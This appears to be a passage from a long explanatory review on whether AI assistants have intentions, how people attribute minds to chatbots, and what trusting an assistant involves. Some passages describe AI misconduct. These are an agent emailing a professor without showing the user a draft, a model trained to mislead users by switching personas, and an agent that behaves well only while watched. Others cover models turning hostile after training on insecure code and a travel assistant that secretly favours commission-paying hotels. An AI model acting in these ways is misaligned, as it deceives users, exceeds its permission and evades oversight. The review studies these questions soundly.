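The professor also doesn't need to know whether the agent has intentions to understand its email. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Stone and Stojnić reject the first claim. They imagine a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's own child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse carries out a test at four, the nurse has followed a meaningful instruction that the doctor never intended to give. Similarly,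 if the agent's email promises a new draft by Friday, the professor can understand and rely on that promise whether or not anything intended to make it.

### A character played by a language model

Several researchers think the aims users detect in an assistant belong to a character the language model is portraying, much as a novelist can write convincingly about a murderer's plans without planning a murder.

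*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) presents an assistant as a model playing a role. Before a conversation, developers add text, hidden from the user, that describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as someone fitting that description would. The rest of the conversation also shapes the role, so users can push the model into a different one, sometimes without meaning to. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser who has not settled on one character, because at any moment a range of characters is compatible with what it has written so far.

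Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. The user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If she regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Someone who took the intentional stance in the ordinary way would expect the same object each time, because a player normally chooses one object at the start and keeps it in mind.

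The account also suggests a way to sort false statements. If a model is making something up, its answers should vary widely when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If it is playing an honest character but has learned a wrong fact, its answers should barely change. A model playing a dishonest character may also be consistent within one conversation, but it has to adapt its story to what each listener knows. If a chatbot selling a used car deceives one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, someone who posed as each buyer in turn could detect the deception.

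These predictions are clearest for a model before developers have given it further training, the case Shanahan and colleagues focus on. They say it is unclear how later training affects their account. They also note that the twenty-questions result would disappear if the chatbot privately wrote down its object at the start. Many current assistants write hidden notes before they reply, and the ordinary stance may predict their behavior better.

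Shevlin raises a deeper difficulty for the role-play account. When an actor plays a frightened man, the actor's intention to seem frightened explains the performance. If a language model has no intentions, nobody is doing the acting, and the success of the account itself needs explaining. One could answer that the model recombines fragments of human behaviour, much as the Surrealists composed sentences by each adding a word without seeing the whole. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, which drifted between voices, but not for assistants that keep a consistent character while they search the web and respond to what they find.

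Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to the further training that turns a language model into a product. The three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In their account, a model first learns from its training text to simulate all kinds of characters, and developers then refine one of these, which they call the Assistant. One can predict the effect of training on a particular answer by asking what sort of character would give it. Training should make the Assistant more like that character in other respects too.

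This prediction about how aims change does not follow from the intentional stance alone, but experiments support it. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. Writing insecure code and expressing hostility have little in common as tasks, but someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious. The same training did not have this wider effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because providing what someone asked for isn't a sign of malice.

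Studies of models' internal activity also provide some support. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports patterns of activity in a model's network that control its character traits. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o which found that a pattern strongly linked to such misbehaviour was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. They warn that researchers may find it easiest to interpret the patterns a model learned from human text, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

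The account has trouble explaining behaviour that no plausible character would show, such as the muddle over 3 + 5, or harmful answers triggered by strings of near-gibberish. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the model's limits as an author. A writer who thinks that water boils at 50 °C may well create a chemist who says so. This explanation is reasonable in each case, but like the earlier appeal to lack of ability, it makes the theory hard to refute.

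In another experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user proposes to flip a coin to decide what to ask for. Heads meant a simple probability question, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The passage stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. By contrast, across many versions of this test, the model without the further training typically gave each side about even odds. The result was part of the user's turn, so the Assistant's preferences had affected words that weren't its own. Either a character's traits can affect the rest of the text, or the model has acquired preferences of its own. The researchers don't think their evidence settles which is true.

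### Whose intentions are they?

If the student's email does quote her teammate's rude remark, who intended to include it? *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) offers a simple answer for language models in general: a model has no will of its own, and the person operating it typically supplies the intent. This fits a program that finishes the user's sentence, but it only partly fits the email, because the student wanted to contact her professor and never thought about the remark.

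The provider's intentions also shape what an assistant does, but indirectly. Somebody at a bank chooses every sentence of a form letter, so the customer can fairly take the letter to express what the bank intends. Stone and Stojnić point out that nobody at an AI company chooses an assistant's sentences in this way. Its developers choose general features, such as a friendly tone or whether the assistant asks before sending an email. If the student thinks the agent sent her email without showing it to her first because it was impatient, she is attributing to a character a decision that the developers made.

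Some people suspect that the language model itself has hidden aims and uses the friendly character to conceal them. Marks and colleagues offer some evidence against the more extreme versions of this idea. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it treated the words as part of a computer file and filled in the rest, without writing a poem or pursuing an agenda. However, the coin experiment is a reason not to rule the idea out.

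Keeling and Street think that the intentions belong to the character, and that the character has a mind, provided that interpretationism is true. They compare the assistant's character with one in Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players act out invented roles. A bard's loyalty to a queen predicts what he will do, but so do the aims of the person playing him. The player's aims also explain what happens when the players stop to argue about the rules, so there is no need to count the bard as an extra mind. They argue that an assistant has no coherent player behind the character, so the character's aims are the best explanation left. They locate the character in the exchange between user and model, not inside the model.

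This also affects how long an intention can last. Jonathan Birch has objected that nothing persists through a conversation with a chatbot, since a computer in Vancouver may produce one reply and a computer in Virginia the next. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the candidates Chalmers considers for what a user is talking to: the model, the hardware, a virtual copy of the model, or the thread of a single conversation. Chalmers chooses the thread, and Keeling and Street likewise hold that a character can survive a change of computer because the conversation's history carries over. On either view, a student who opens a new conversation should not expect the agent to pursue yesterday's aims unless the software has saved them.

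A correct account of the character's intentions can still miss how a user is misled. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character lies, because Bob honestly doesn't know who won and Alice never gets the question, but the user is still misled, as the developers intended.

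## Which mental states people attribute to assistants, and how this affects trust

Most users form a view of an assistant's mind without asking what having a mind requires. For example, a user might say that her assistant has a good memory but doesn't care about her. She is attributing an ability to it but not a feeling, and she could be wrong about either. People rarely attribute a complete human mind to an assistant, so the effect on trust may depend on which mental states they attribute to it.

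### How people divide up a mind

Psychologists used to assume that people judge how much mind something has on a single scale. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested this with 13 characters, including a baby, an adult woman, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. In most of the surveys, each respondent compared pairs of characters on one capacity, such as feeling pain. From 2,399 completed surveys, the researchers found which of 18 capacities produced similar rankings of the characters.

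The capacities formed two groups, experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, while agency covered self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. Respondents credited God, for example, with a lot of agency but little experience.

The two groups also correlated with different moral judgments. Respondents thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match), and they found the idea of harming characters with more experience more painful (0.85). If this pattern holds for assistants, a student who thinks her agent can plan would be more likely to blame it for a bad email, and one who thinks it has feelings would be more reluctant to insult it. But the correlations are based on just 13 characters, only one of which was a machine.

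*Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) argued that this method shows how people compare beings, not how they think the parts of a mind fit together. Respondents asked about joy may rank the characters in much the same order as respondents asked about pain, even if nobody thinks joy and pain are closely related. Weisman and colleagues instead had each participant rate a character on 40 capacities. They began with a beetle and a robot because people disagree about which capacities these have, and the disagreements show which capacities people think go together.

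Four studies with about 1,400 participants all produced three groups of mental capacities, which the researchers called body (such as hunger, pain and tiredness), heart (such as pride, guilt and telling right from wrong) and mind (such as remembering, seeing and working towards a goal). When they used Gray and colleagues' method, they got the original two groups. Both patterns therefore seem real, but they are answers to different questions. Researchers still disagree about the number of dimensions. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* argues for one, and even in Gray and colleagues' data, experience accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings and agency for only 8%.

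People rate language models much higher on cognitive capacities than on emotional or physiological ones. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100. The average was 59 for ten capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and 12 for ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among another 470 Americans. On a scale from 1 to 7, language models averaged 4.6 for cognitive capacities, 1.8 for emotional ones and 1.1 for physiological ones such as feeling tired.

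Intentions are harder to classify. In Weisman and colleagues' studies, "having intentions" belonged about equally to body, heart and mind. In Chen and colleagues' ratings of language models, it was grouped with emotional states, as were holding beliefs and having thoughts. Yet Colombatto and colleagues found that ratings of planning and deciding were grouped with ratings of memory and knowledge. So a user may say that an assistant plans well but has no intentions. She may only mean that it isn't conscious of its aims, and still predict its behaviour from its goals. Weisman and colleagues suspected that academic and everyday uses of "holding beliefs" differ in a similar way, because many people may take the phrase to mean having moral convictions. Asking people whether assistants have intentions is therefore a poor test of whether they take the intentional stance towards them.

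### Being polite to a computer

People may also treat a machine socially without attributing a mind to it. Clifford Nass and colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s under the name "computers are social actors". Their method, as Schechtman describes it in *Media Inequality*, was to take a robust finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer and rerun the experiment.

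People give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. An experiment published in 1994 tested whether they are polite to computers in the same way. Students worked with a computer program that presented facts, tested them and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some then rated the program on the same computer, and others on an identical computer in another room. The average score was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Each group had only ten students, but the result was striking because the program had no voice or face and never used the word "I".

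Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, concluded that people's interactions with computers are "fundamentally social and natural, just like interactions in real life". They argued that people evolved quick, automatic reactions to social cues because, until recently, only living creatures, mostly humans, behaved in richly social ways, and that people now react the same way when the cues come from a machine. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that even users who denied that computers warranted social treatment had these reactions. On this account, someone can thank an assistant without believing that it appreciates thanks.

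If the reaction is automatic and universal, thirty years of experience with computers should not have removed it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with the original script and 132 participants. The average score was 5.7 on both computers. Heyselaar suggests that today's participants may have been polite on both because they assume that all computers share data, but favours the explanation that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new.

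Other attempts have had mixed results. *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, lists Leichtmann and Nitsch's 2020 version with a robot as a failure. Participants in *One size fits all?* were less considerate towards robots than towards people. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers socially, while those aged 43 to 51 still do, and suggests familiarity as the reason. But people in their forties have generally used computers for longer than the younger group, so growing up with computers may matter more than years of use.

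The claim that everyone always responds to computers as they do to people has not held up. But a plain desktop program is a weak test of how people respond to chatbots, which hold conversations and call themselves "I". *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* found that human-sounding messages still increased people's sense of dealing with a social being, although the effects were generally smaller than in the 2019 study it repeated.

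### Whose advice people take

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who attribute a mind to ChatGPT are more willing to follow its advice. Participants rated its capacities and answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

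The advice was right 62% of the time, and participants' first answers were right 63% of the time. The two conflicted on 39% of the questions, and participants switched to the advice in 58% of those cases. Because the advice was no better than their own answers, switching left their overall accuracy almost unchanged. Participants followed conflicting advice about as often in the second half of the task as in the first, perhaps because the task gave them little chance to learn which answers were correct.

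When participants rated how likely ChatGPT was to have conscious experiences, 43% gave it the lowest possible score, while the other 57% allowed at least some possibility. Those who attributed more consciousness to it were not more willing to take its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero even after doubling their sample. The evidence against a positive link was much clearer, since the data were about 50 times more probable with no link than with a positive one.

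Attributed intelligence, by contrast, strongly predicted advice-taking. People who rated ChatGPT higher on capacities such as memory and knowledge switched to its answers more often, while those who rated it higher on feelings switched slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be biased or unpredictable. This would also help explain the result for consciousness, because participants who attributed consciousness to ChatGPT tended to attribute both feelings and intelligence to it, and these could have opposite effects on advice-taking.

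People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported trusting its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), even though they did not follow it more often. People who reported more general trust did take more advice (0.41), but a correlation of that size means that differences in one account for only about 17% of the differences in the other. A belief can therefore be related to how much trust people report without being related to how often they take advice. The link between attributed consciousness and trust in ChatGPT on the countries task itself was much weaker (0.11) and statistically inconclusive.

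Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a later group of 604 people, who answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. People who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, while attributing emotional capacities to them made no clear difference. The analysis was exploratory, but Colombatto and colleagues found a similar result using different questions, which makes a chance finding less likely.

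Neither result shows that believing an assistant is intelligent makes people follow it. Enthusiasm for technology might lead someone both to rate ChatGPT highly and to defer to it. Taking a lot of advice might also lead people to decide that the adviser is intelligent. Colombatto and colleagues have some evidence against this second explanation, because half of their participants gave their ratings before the advice task and half afterwards, and the average intelligence ratings were nearly the same (58 and 60). But they did not try to change participants' beliefs, so they can't rule out a shared cause such as enthusiasm.

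### Changing the description or the chatbot

Chen and colleagues tried to change people's beliefs about language models. They randomly assigned their first 470 participants to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's stances. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

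The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities from 4.5 in the other groups to 5.0, and for emotional capacities from 1.6 to 2.1. Ratings for physiological capacities barely changed. The overall increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had drawn their own conclusions about the others. The machine and tool videos had no such effect. Because participants were randomly assigned to the videos, the companion video must have caused the difference. It had the same effect on the new group of 604 nine months later.

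Seeing more of a mind in language models did not lead people to report more trust in them. Stated trust in the models' outputs was lowest after the companion video (4.3 out of 7) and highest after the tool video (4.8). This is a reason to doubt that attributing consciousness to ChatGPT caused the higher general trust that Colombatto and colleagues' participants reported.

Chen and colleagues also used the second group to test whether the videos changed reliance. Each participant answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether cockroaches or moon jellyfish went into space first. Theta answered half of them correctly, and half of its explanations contradicted the answer they were supposed to support. Reliance was measured by how often a participant's final answer matched Theta's. The answers matched 74% to 77% of the time in all four groups, with no significant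 difference between them.

The machine video made people more careful about contradictions. Participants as a whole agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 62% when it was not, but those who had seen the machine video agreed with it only 57% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent. By contrast, in Rismani and colleagues' cover-letter experiment, people who had watched an explanation of how the assistant worked accepted relatively more faulty suggestions. Chen and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they had about 150 people in each group rather than 24, but a drop of a few percentage points on trivia questions is a modest benefit.

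While the videos changed how people thought about language models in general, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied how a chatbot behaved. In the study, 115 people, mostly students, exchanged more than 2,000 messages with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of the participants, hidden instructions gave the chatbot a minimal, medium or maximal level of warmth and, separately, of competence. Each person tried all nine combinations and rated each on scales from 1 to 7.

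Competence affected trust much more than warmth did. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised the average trust rating by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 points for warmth. Warmth raised the human-likeness rating by 1.3 points, while competence made no clear difference to it. People could therefore find a chatbot more human without trusting it much more. Most of the improvement came between the minimal and medium levels, so making a reasonably friendly chatbot even friendlier added little.

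For the remaining participants, the researchers varied two kinds of empathy. Participants trusted a chatbot about half a point more when it showed that it understood what the user was thinking or feeling. When it appeared to share the user's feelings, they found it more human but did not trust it more.

The small effect of warmth on trust may partly be an effect of perceived competence. Participants rated the warmest chatbot 0.4 points more competent than the coldest, although the researchers had set the two qualities separately. They also rated the understanding chatbot 0.8 points more competent, but not the one that shared feelings. Everything that raised trust therefore also raised perceived competence. Warmth could still have had some effect of its own, but this design can't separate it from the effect of perceived competence.

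The 2.3-point difference probably overstates how much competence would affect people's trust in real products. People who try a deliberately poor chatbot and a good one in the same session will notice the contrast, and they are right to trust the poor one less. Kadambi and colleagues also measured only the trust people reported, not whether they followed the chatbot's advice.

### How the findings fit together

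In Chen and colleagues' study, people with a higher opinion of language models' cognitive capacities relied on Theta more. The companion video raised people's opinion of these capacities but did not significantly increase reliance.

The sizes of the effects largely explain this. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, each extra point of attributed cognitive capacity was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta. In the first study, the companion video raised attributed cognitive capacity by about half a point. Even if the association were entirely causal, that increase would raise agreement only from about 75.5% to 77%. Agreement in the companion group was 76.6%, but the margin of error was around five percentage points either way, so the experiment could not have detected a change that small.

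The video also raised attributions of emotion by the same half point. If Colombatto and colleagues are right that people are slightly less likely to take factual advice from an assistant they think has feelings, this would have offset some of the gain. Earlier research on human-like machines has the same problem. Colombatto and colleagues cite several studies in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had cues such as a name and a voice. Such cues may make a car seem both more intelligent and more capable of feeling, so the studies can't show which of these impressions increased trust.

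The experiments support three causal claims. Describing language models as companions makes people attribute more of a mind to them. Describing them as machines makes people somewhat less likely to accept an answer that contradicts itself. People also say they trust a chatbot more when it behaves more competently. But the evidence that people rely on an assistant more because they think it is intelligent is still mainly correlational. To test that claim, researchers would need to make an assistant seem more intelligent without making it seem more emotional or changing its answers, and then measure whether people follow its advice more often.

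The results for reliance also come only from factual questions with two possible answers. Colombatto and colleagues expect an assistant's apparent capacity for emotion to matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health. The topics in Kadambi and colleagues' study included relationships, healthy living, biology and American history. People found the chatbot more human when they discussed the two personal topics (4.1 against 3.3 in the warmth and competence group), but they did not trust it any more or less. However, someone who says she trusts a chatbot about biology probably means that its facts are right, whereas after asking about her boyfriend she may mean that it took her side or that it won't pass on what she told it.

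## What it means to trust an assistant

Someone might trust an assistant because it gets the facts right, takes her side or keeps her secrets. These three reasons correspond fairly closely to ability, benevolence and integrity, which *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) identifies as the grounds on which people trust colleagues and managers. Researchers who study trust in machines have since borrowed much of this account.

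Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Suppose a student is willing to let an AI agent email her professor while she is in class and can't watch it. A bad message would embarrass her, but she expects the agent to write a good one, so by this definition she trusts it with the email.

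Ability means skill in a particular area, so a gifted analyst may be the wrong choice for calling an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do the other person good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts. A dealer who consistently puts profit first has integrity in this sense only to people who accept that principle.

Any one of these qualities can be missing when the others are present. Suppose an employee is thinking of telling a senior manager about a mistake she made. A capable and principled manager with no attachment to her might use the information to help the company at her expense. A devoted manager who doesn't know who should hear about the mistake could damage her career while trying to protect it.

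Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. Mayer and colleagues propose that people weigh how much they trust someone against the risk they see in the situation, and take the risk if their trust is greater. The student might therefore let her agent look up a deadline but not send an email, even if she trusts it equally with both tasks, because sending the email seems riskier.

### Two accounts that cover machines

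*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on people who work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Three kinds of information support this attitude. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

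Lee and See match performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence. Performance and ability are nearly the same, but the other matches are looser. A method can suit a task without reflecting any principle, and people can use a system as its designers intended even if the designers did not intend to benefit them. Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions, so a user who thinks a system is on her side has to base that belief on what its designers wanted.

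Trust between people often begins with reliable behaviour and later extends to motives. Lee and See cite a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray in which this order was reversed. The operators read a description of the automation's purpose and had high trust in that purpose from the start. Many people also first learn about an assistant from its provider's description.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, treat trust as a set of beliefs that lead someone to hand over a task. She has a goal, and she believes that the other party is competent to achieve it and will actually do what she needs. She also believes that she depends on the other party, or at least that she will do better with its help. If the other party has a mind, she has to believe that it intends to do the task and won't change its mind. Castelfranchi and Falcone express the degree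 of trust as a product:

trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Each term measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly she holds one of four beliefs: that circumstances allow the task, that the other party can do it, that it intends to, and that it will stick to that intention. The formula assumes that these beliefs are independent.

Suppose the student is choosing between two agents and is certain about opportunity and persistence for both. She is 90% sure that the first can write a good email but only 60% sure that it is trying to. For the second, these figures are reversed. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.54 for each agent, but she has good reason to treat the agents differently. She can help a weak writer by giving it clearer notes, but clearer notes are little use if the agent is trying to do something else.

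Castelfranchi and Falcone reject the view, common in economics, that trust is only an estimate of the chance of success. An anxious father whose daughter is going out with a boy from his son's school asks his son what the boy is like, rather than how likely she is to come to harm.

| | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Castelfranchi and Falcone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What trust is | Willingness to be vulnerable | An attitude, based on beliefs | Beliefs about another party, relative to a goal |
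| Can it do the task? | Ability | Performance | Competence |
| How does it go about things? | Integrity: acceptable principles | Process: suitable methods | No separate ground |
| What is it aiming at? | Benevolence: the user's good, apart from profit | Purpose: what its designers intended | Willingness: doing the task, for whatever reason |
| Who or what can people trust? | A party that seems to act by its own will | A person or a machine | Anything that can do the task, with or without a mind |

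In all three accounts, trust comes before action, involves risk, applies to a particular task and requires more than skill. They differ mainly on motive. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, a courier who delivers a parcel only for the money can score as highly as one who cares about the person waiting for it. Mayer and colleagues would count only the second as benevolent.

### Reliance, confidence and trustworthiness

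People can rely on something they don't trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy food there, but they no longer trust the shop. An employee whose company provides only one assistant may be in the same position. People can also trust something without relying on it, as when operators trust an automatic system and mean to use it but don't have time to switch it on.

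Confidence has at least two meanings in this literature. Mayer and colleagues follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people are confident rather than trusting when they don't consider the alternatives. For example, most people leave home in the morning without wondering whether to carry a weapon. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, use the word for expectations based on outside rules. A patient may know nothing about her surgeon's motives but feel confident because of professional licensing and the law. A customer might let her bank's assistant move money because the bank has to refund any mistake, even if she has no opinion of the assistant.

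Trustworthiness is a quality of the party someone might trust, so people can fail to trust a trustworthy assistant, and they can trust a swindler. In the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, a single bizarre answer put some parents off a chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. Those parents may have trusted the chatbot less than it deserved.

Being predictable is also different from being trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Everyone can predict what this boss will do, so nobody wants to report a problem.

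### Can a machine betray anyone?

Some philosophers think that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Their argument draws on Baier's view that to trust someone is to depend on her good will, as opposed to her habits, her fears or her self-interest. The philosopher Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Applied to machines, the argument is:

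1. Someone who trusts, and does not merely rely, is open to betrayal.
2. Only a party capable of good or ill will can betray anyone.
3. Machines have neither good nor ill will.

For the philosopher Karen Jones, trusting someone includes expecting her to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her". A machine can't be moved in this way, so nobody can trust one in this sense. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) cites Jones and contrasts AI systems with human clinicians, who can be motivated to act in a patient's interests. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) raises the practical worry that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see these systems as more human than they are.

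Betraying someone's trust is different from disappointing them. Edward Hinchman points out in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* that someone can do exactly what a friend trusted her to do and still betray that trust, for instance if she did it only because somebody forced her. Trust therefore concerns why someone acts as well as what she does, and a list of an assistant's successes doesn't show why it acted as it did.

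#### Commitments and the people who make them

Katherine Hawley distinguishes trust from reliance by commitment rather than good will. In her account, people trust someone when they think that person has committed to a task and they count on that person to keep the commitment. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but has no right to feel betrayed on a day when there aren't any, because nobody committed to providing them.

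Hawley's account of trust does not require good will, but it would require a machine to have commitments. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) adopts this account and argues that honesty depends on trust, not mere reliance, and so applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons. If an agent's settings page promises that the agent will ask before paying for anything, the company is the obvious party to hold to that promise.

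Manzini and colleagues describe the reply that users can trust a machine indirectly, by trusting the people who design, build or test it. Those people can make commitments, and they can care or fail to care about users. If a company quietly removes the payment check it promised, its customers can fairly say it betrayed them.

The reply is weaker when an agent does something that nobody at the company intended or could reasonably have foreseen. The company may then have betrayed no one, but the user was relying on the agent's choices as well as the company's care.

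#### A working substitute for good will

Good will is useful to the person who depends on it mainly because it covers situations nobody mentioned. A student who asks a well-meaning friend to write an email doesn't have to list the remarks to leave out. Even if machines feel nothing for their users, an assistant would have a functional counterpart of benevolence if it reliably adjusted its actions to protect the student's interests, including where she had given no instructions.

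The broader accounts of trust allow for this. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that the trusted party need not have goals and beliefs, and in *Trust* (2020) they again apply the concept to instruments and technologies. Mayer and colleagues require only that the trusting person perceives the other party as acting by its own will.

Hinchman's example shows why good behaviour alone would be weak evidence of such a counterpart. An agent that protects the student only while its developers monitor it resembles the friend who acts under pressure. One could also turn Jones's condition into a test by telling the agent that the student is counting on it and won't be able to check the message. If the agent then takes less care, it lacks even the working substitute.

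The substitute would also have to include respect for limits. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. He is untrustworthy even if he means well, because the parents entrusted him only with the child. Some of the students whose agent emailed a professor without showing them a draft had a similar complaint, since even a well-written message left open whether the agent should have sent it.

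Manzini and colleagues give another reason to speak of trust. AI systems are complex, opaque and partly autonomous, so users are uncertain what they will do, and every trust relationship involves uncertainty. But uncertainty alone isn't enough for trust, since, as Mayer and colleagues observe, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain without trusting the weather. Unlike the weather, an assistant responds to what its user wants, which supports the functional reply more than it supports the argument from uncertainty.

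The argument against trusting machines succeeds if trust has to mean depending on good will, because nobody has shown that assistants care about their users. But it does not show that people are confused when they are willing to be vulnerable to an assistant. Whether they choose well depends on what the assistant is like and who controls it.

### Skill and shared interests

Manzini and colleagues, who all worked at Google, which makes assistants, argue that whether such trust is justified depends on the competence and alignment of both the assistant and its developers. The assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do, and it must be aligned with the user's values and interests. Its developers must be competent enough to build such an assistant and have motives and commitments that lead them to build it for the user's benefit.

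An assistant may be misaligned by accident. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant whose developers trained it on a Reddit forum where people without medical training discuss their symptoms. The assistant gives persuasive but unsafe advice, which the developers never wanted. An assistant can also do what its developers want when that differs from what the user wants. The user may not be able to tell, because the company knows far more than she does about what the product is designed to achieve.

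Manzini and colleagues say that alignment includes both integrity and benevolence, but it is a less demanding standard than the benevolence Mayer and colleagues described. Their definition sets aside the profit motive, whereas alignment can be met by a company that looks after its subscribers only because they would otherwise cancel. Baier describes a shopkeeper who has both motives. Customers can rely on his concern for profits to make him guard against poisoners, and can also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't cost him money.

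The lower standard helps users because outsiders can investigate how a company makes its money more easily than whether it means well. But the company's interests may no longer match its users' interests if its business model changes.

### A skilled assistant that earns commission

Manzini and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, but the assistant is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. Suppose she asks for a quiet hotel near a conference. The assistant interprets the request correctly and books a quiet hotel that pays the assistant's provider a commission. She sleeps well and is pleased with the booking, although an equally quiet hotel next door costs €20 a night less.

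She has good evidence of the assistant's ability, but she can't learn anything from it about the hotel next door. Mayer and colleagues expected people to learn about someone's benevolence as a relationship develops, but further bookings would only give her more evidence of ability. Her trust would probably still grow, since the people in Kadambi and colleagues' study said they trusted a chatbot much more when it behaved competently.

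By Mayer and colleagues' account, the assistant has ability but lacks benevolence, and its integrity depends on whether she would accept the commission as a principle for choosing hotels. By Lee and See's account, the assistant performs excellently and she is using it as its designers intended, so she would have to ask whether they intended to help her. With Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, the answer depends on her goal. If she wants a quiet hotel, every term in the formula is high. If she wants the best hotel for her money, the assistant may have no intention of finding it. People seldom state the fuller goal, because they would expect a friend to assume it.

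Better engineering would not necessarily help. Making an assistant follow its developers' aims more closely could fix the medical assistant trained on Reddit, but it would make this one better at selling. Greater skill could also make it better at selling, for instance by letting it estimate the highest price she would accept. The formula does not account for this danger because it measures the chance of success, not the size of the loss. Castelfranchi and Falcone treat losses separately, by allowing people to refuse a risk when the possible damage is too great, however unlikely.

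If the hotel that paid commission had also been the cheapest, she would have lost nothing. But the assistant would have chosen it even if it hadn't been, so her interests and the provider's would have coincided by luck, and she would have no reason to expect the same next time.

A commercial assistant can still be worth trusting. Human travel agents earn commission too, and no company's interests match its customers' completely. Manzini and colleagues ask only that assistants and developers be "appropriately aligned", which leaves open how much alignment is enough. A reasonable answer is that it depends on the task. The commission gives the traveller a reason to distrust the assistant's choice between two hotels, but not the check-in time it gives her or its translation of an email from the hotel, because the provider gains nothing from getting those wrong.

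She can draw that line only if she knows about the commission. Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust that is reasonable given the user's evidence from trust that is deserved. If the provider hides the payments and describes the product as a personal assistant that works for her, she may have good reasons to trust its recommendations and still be wrong to do so.

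## Relying on an assistant's advice to the right degree

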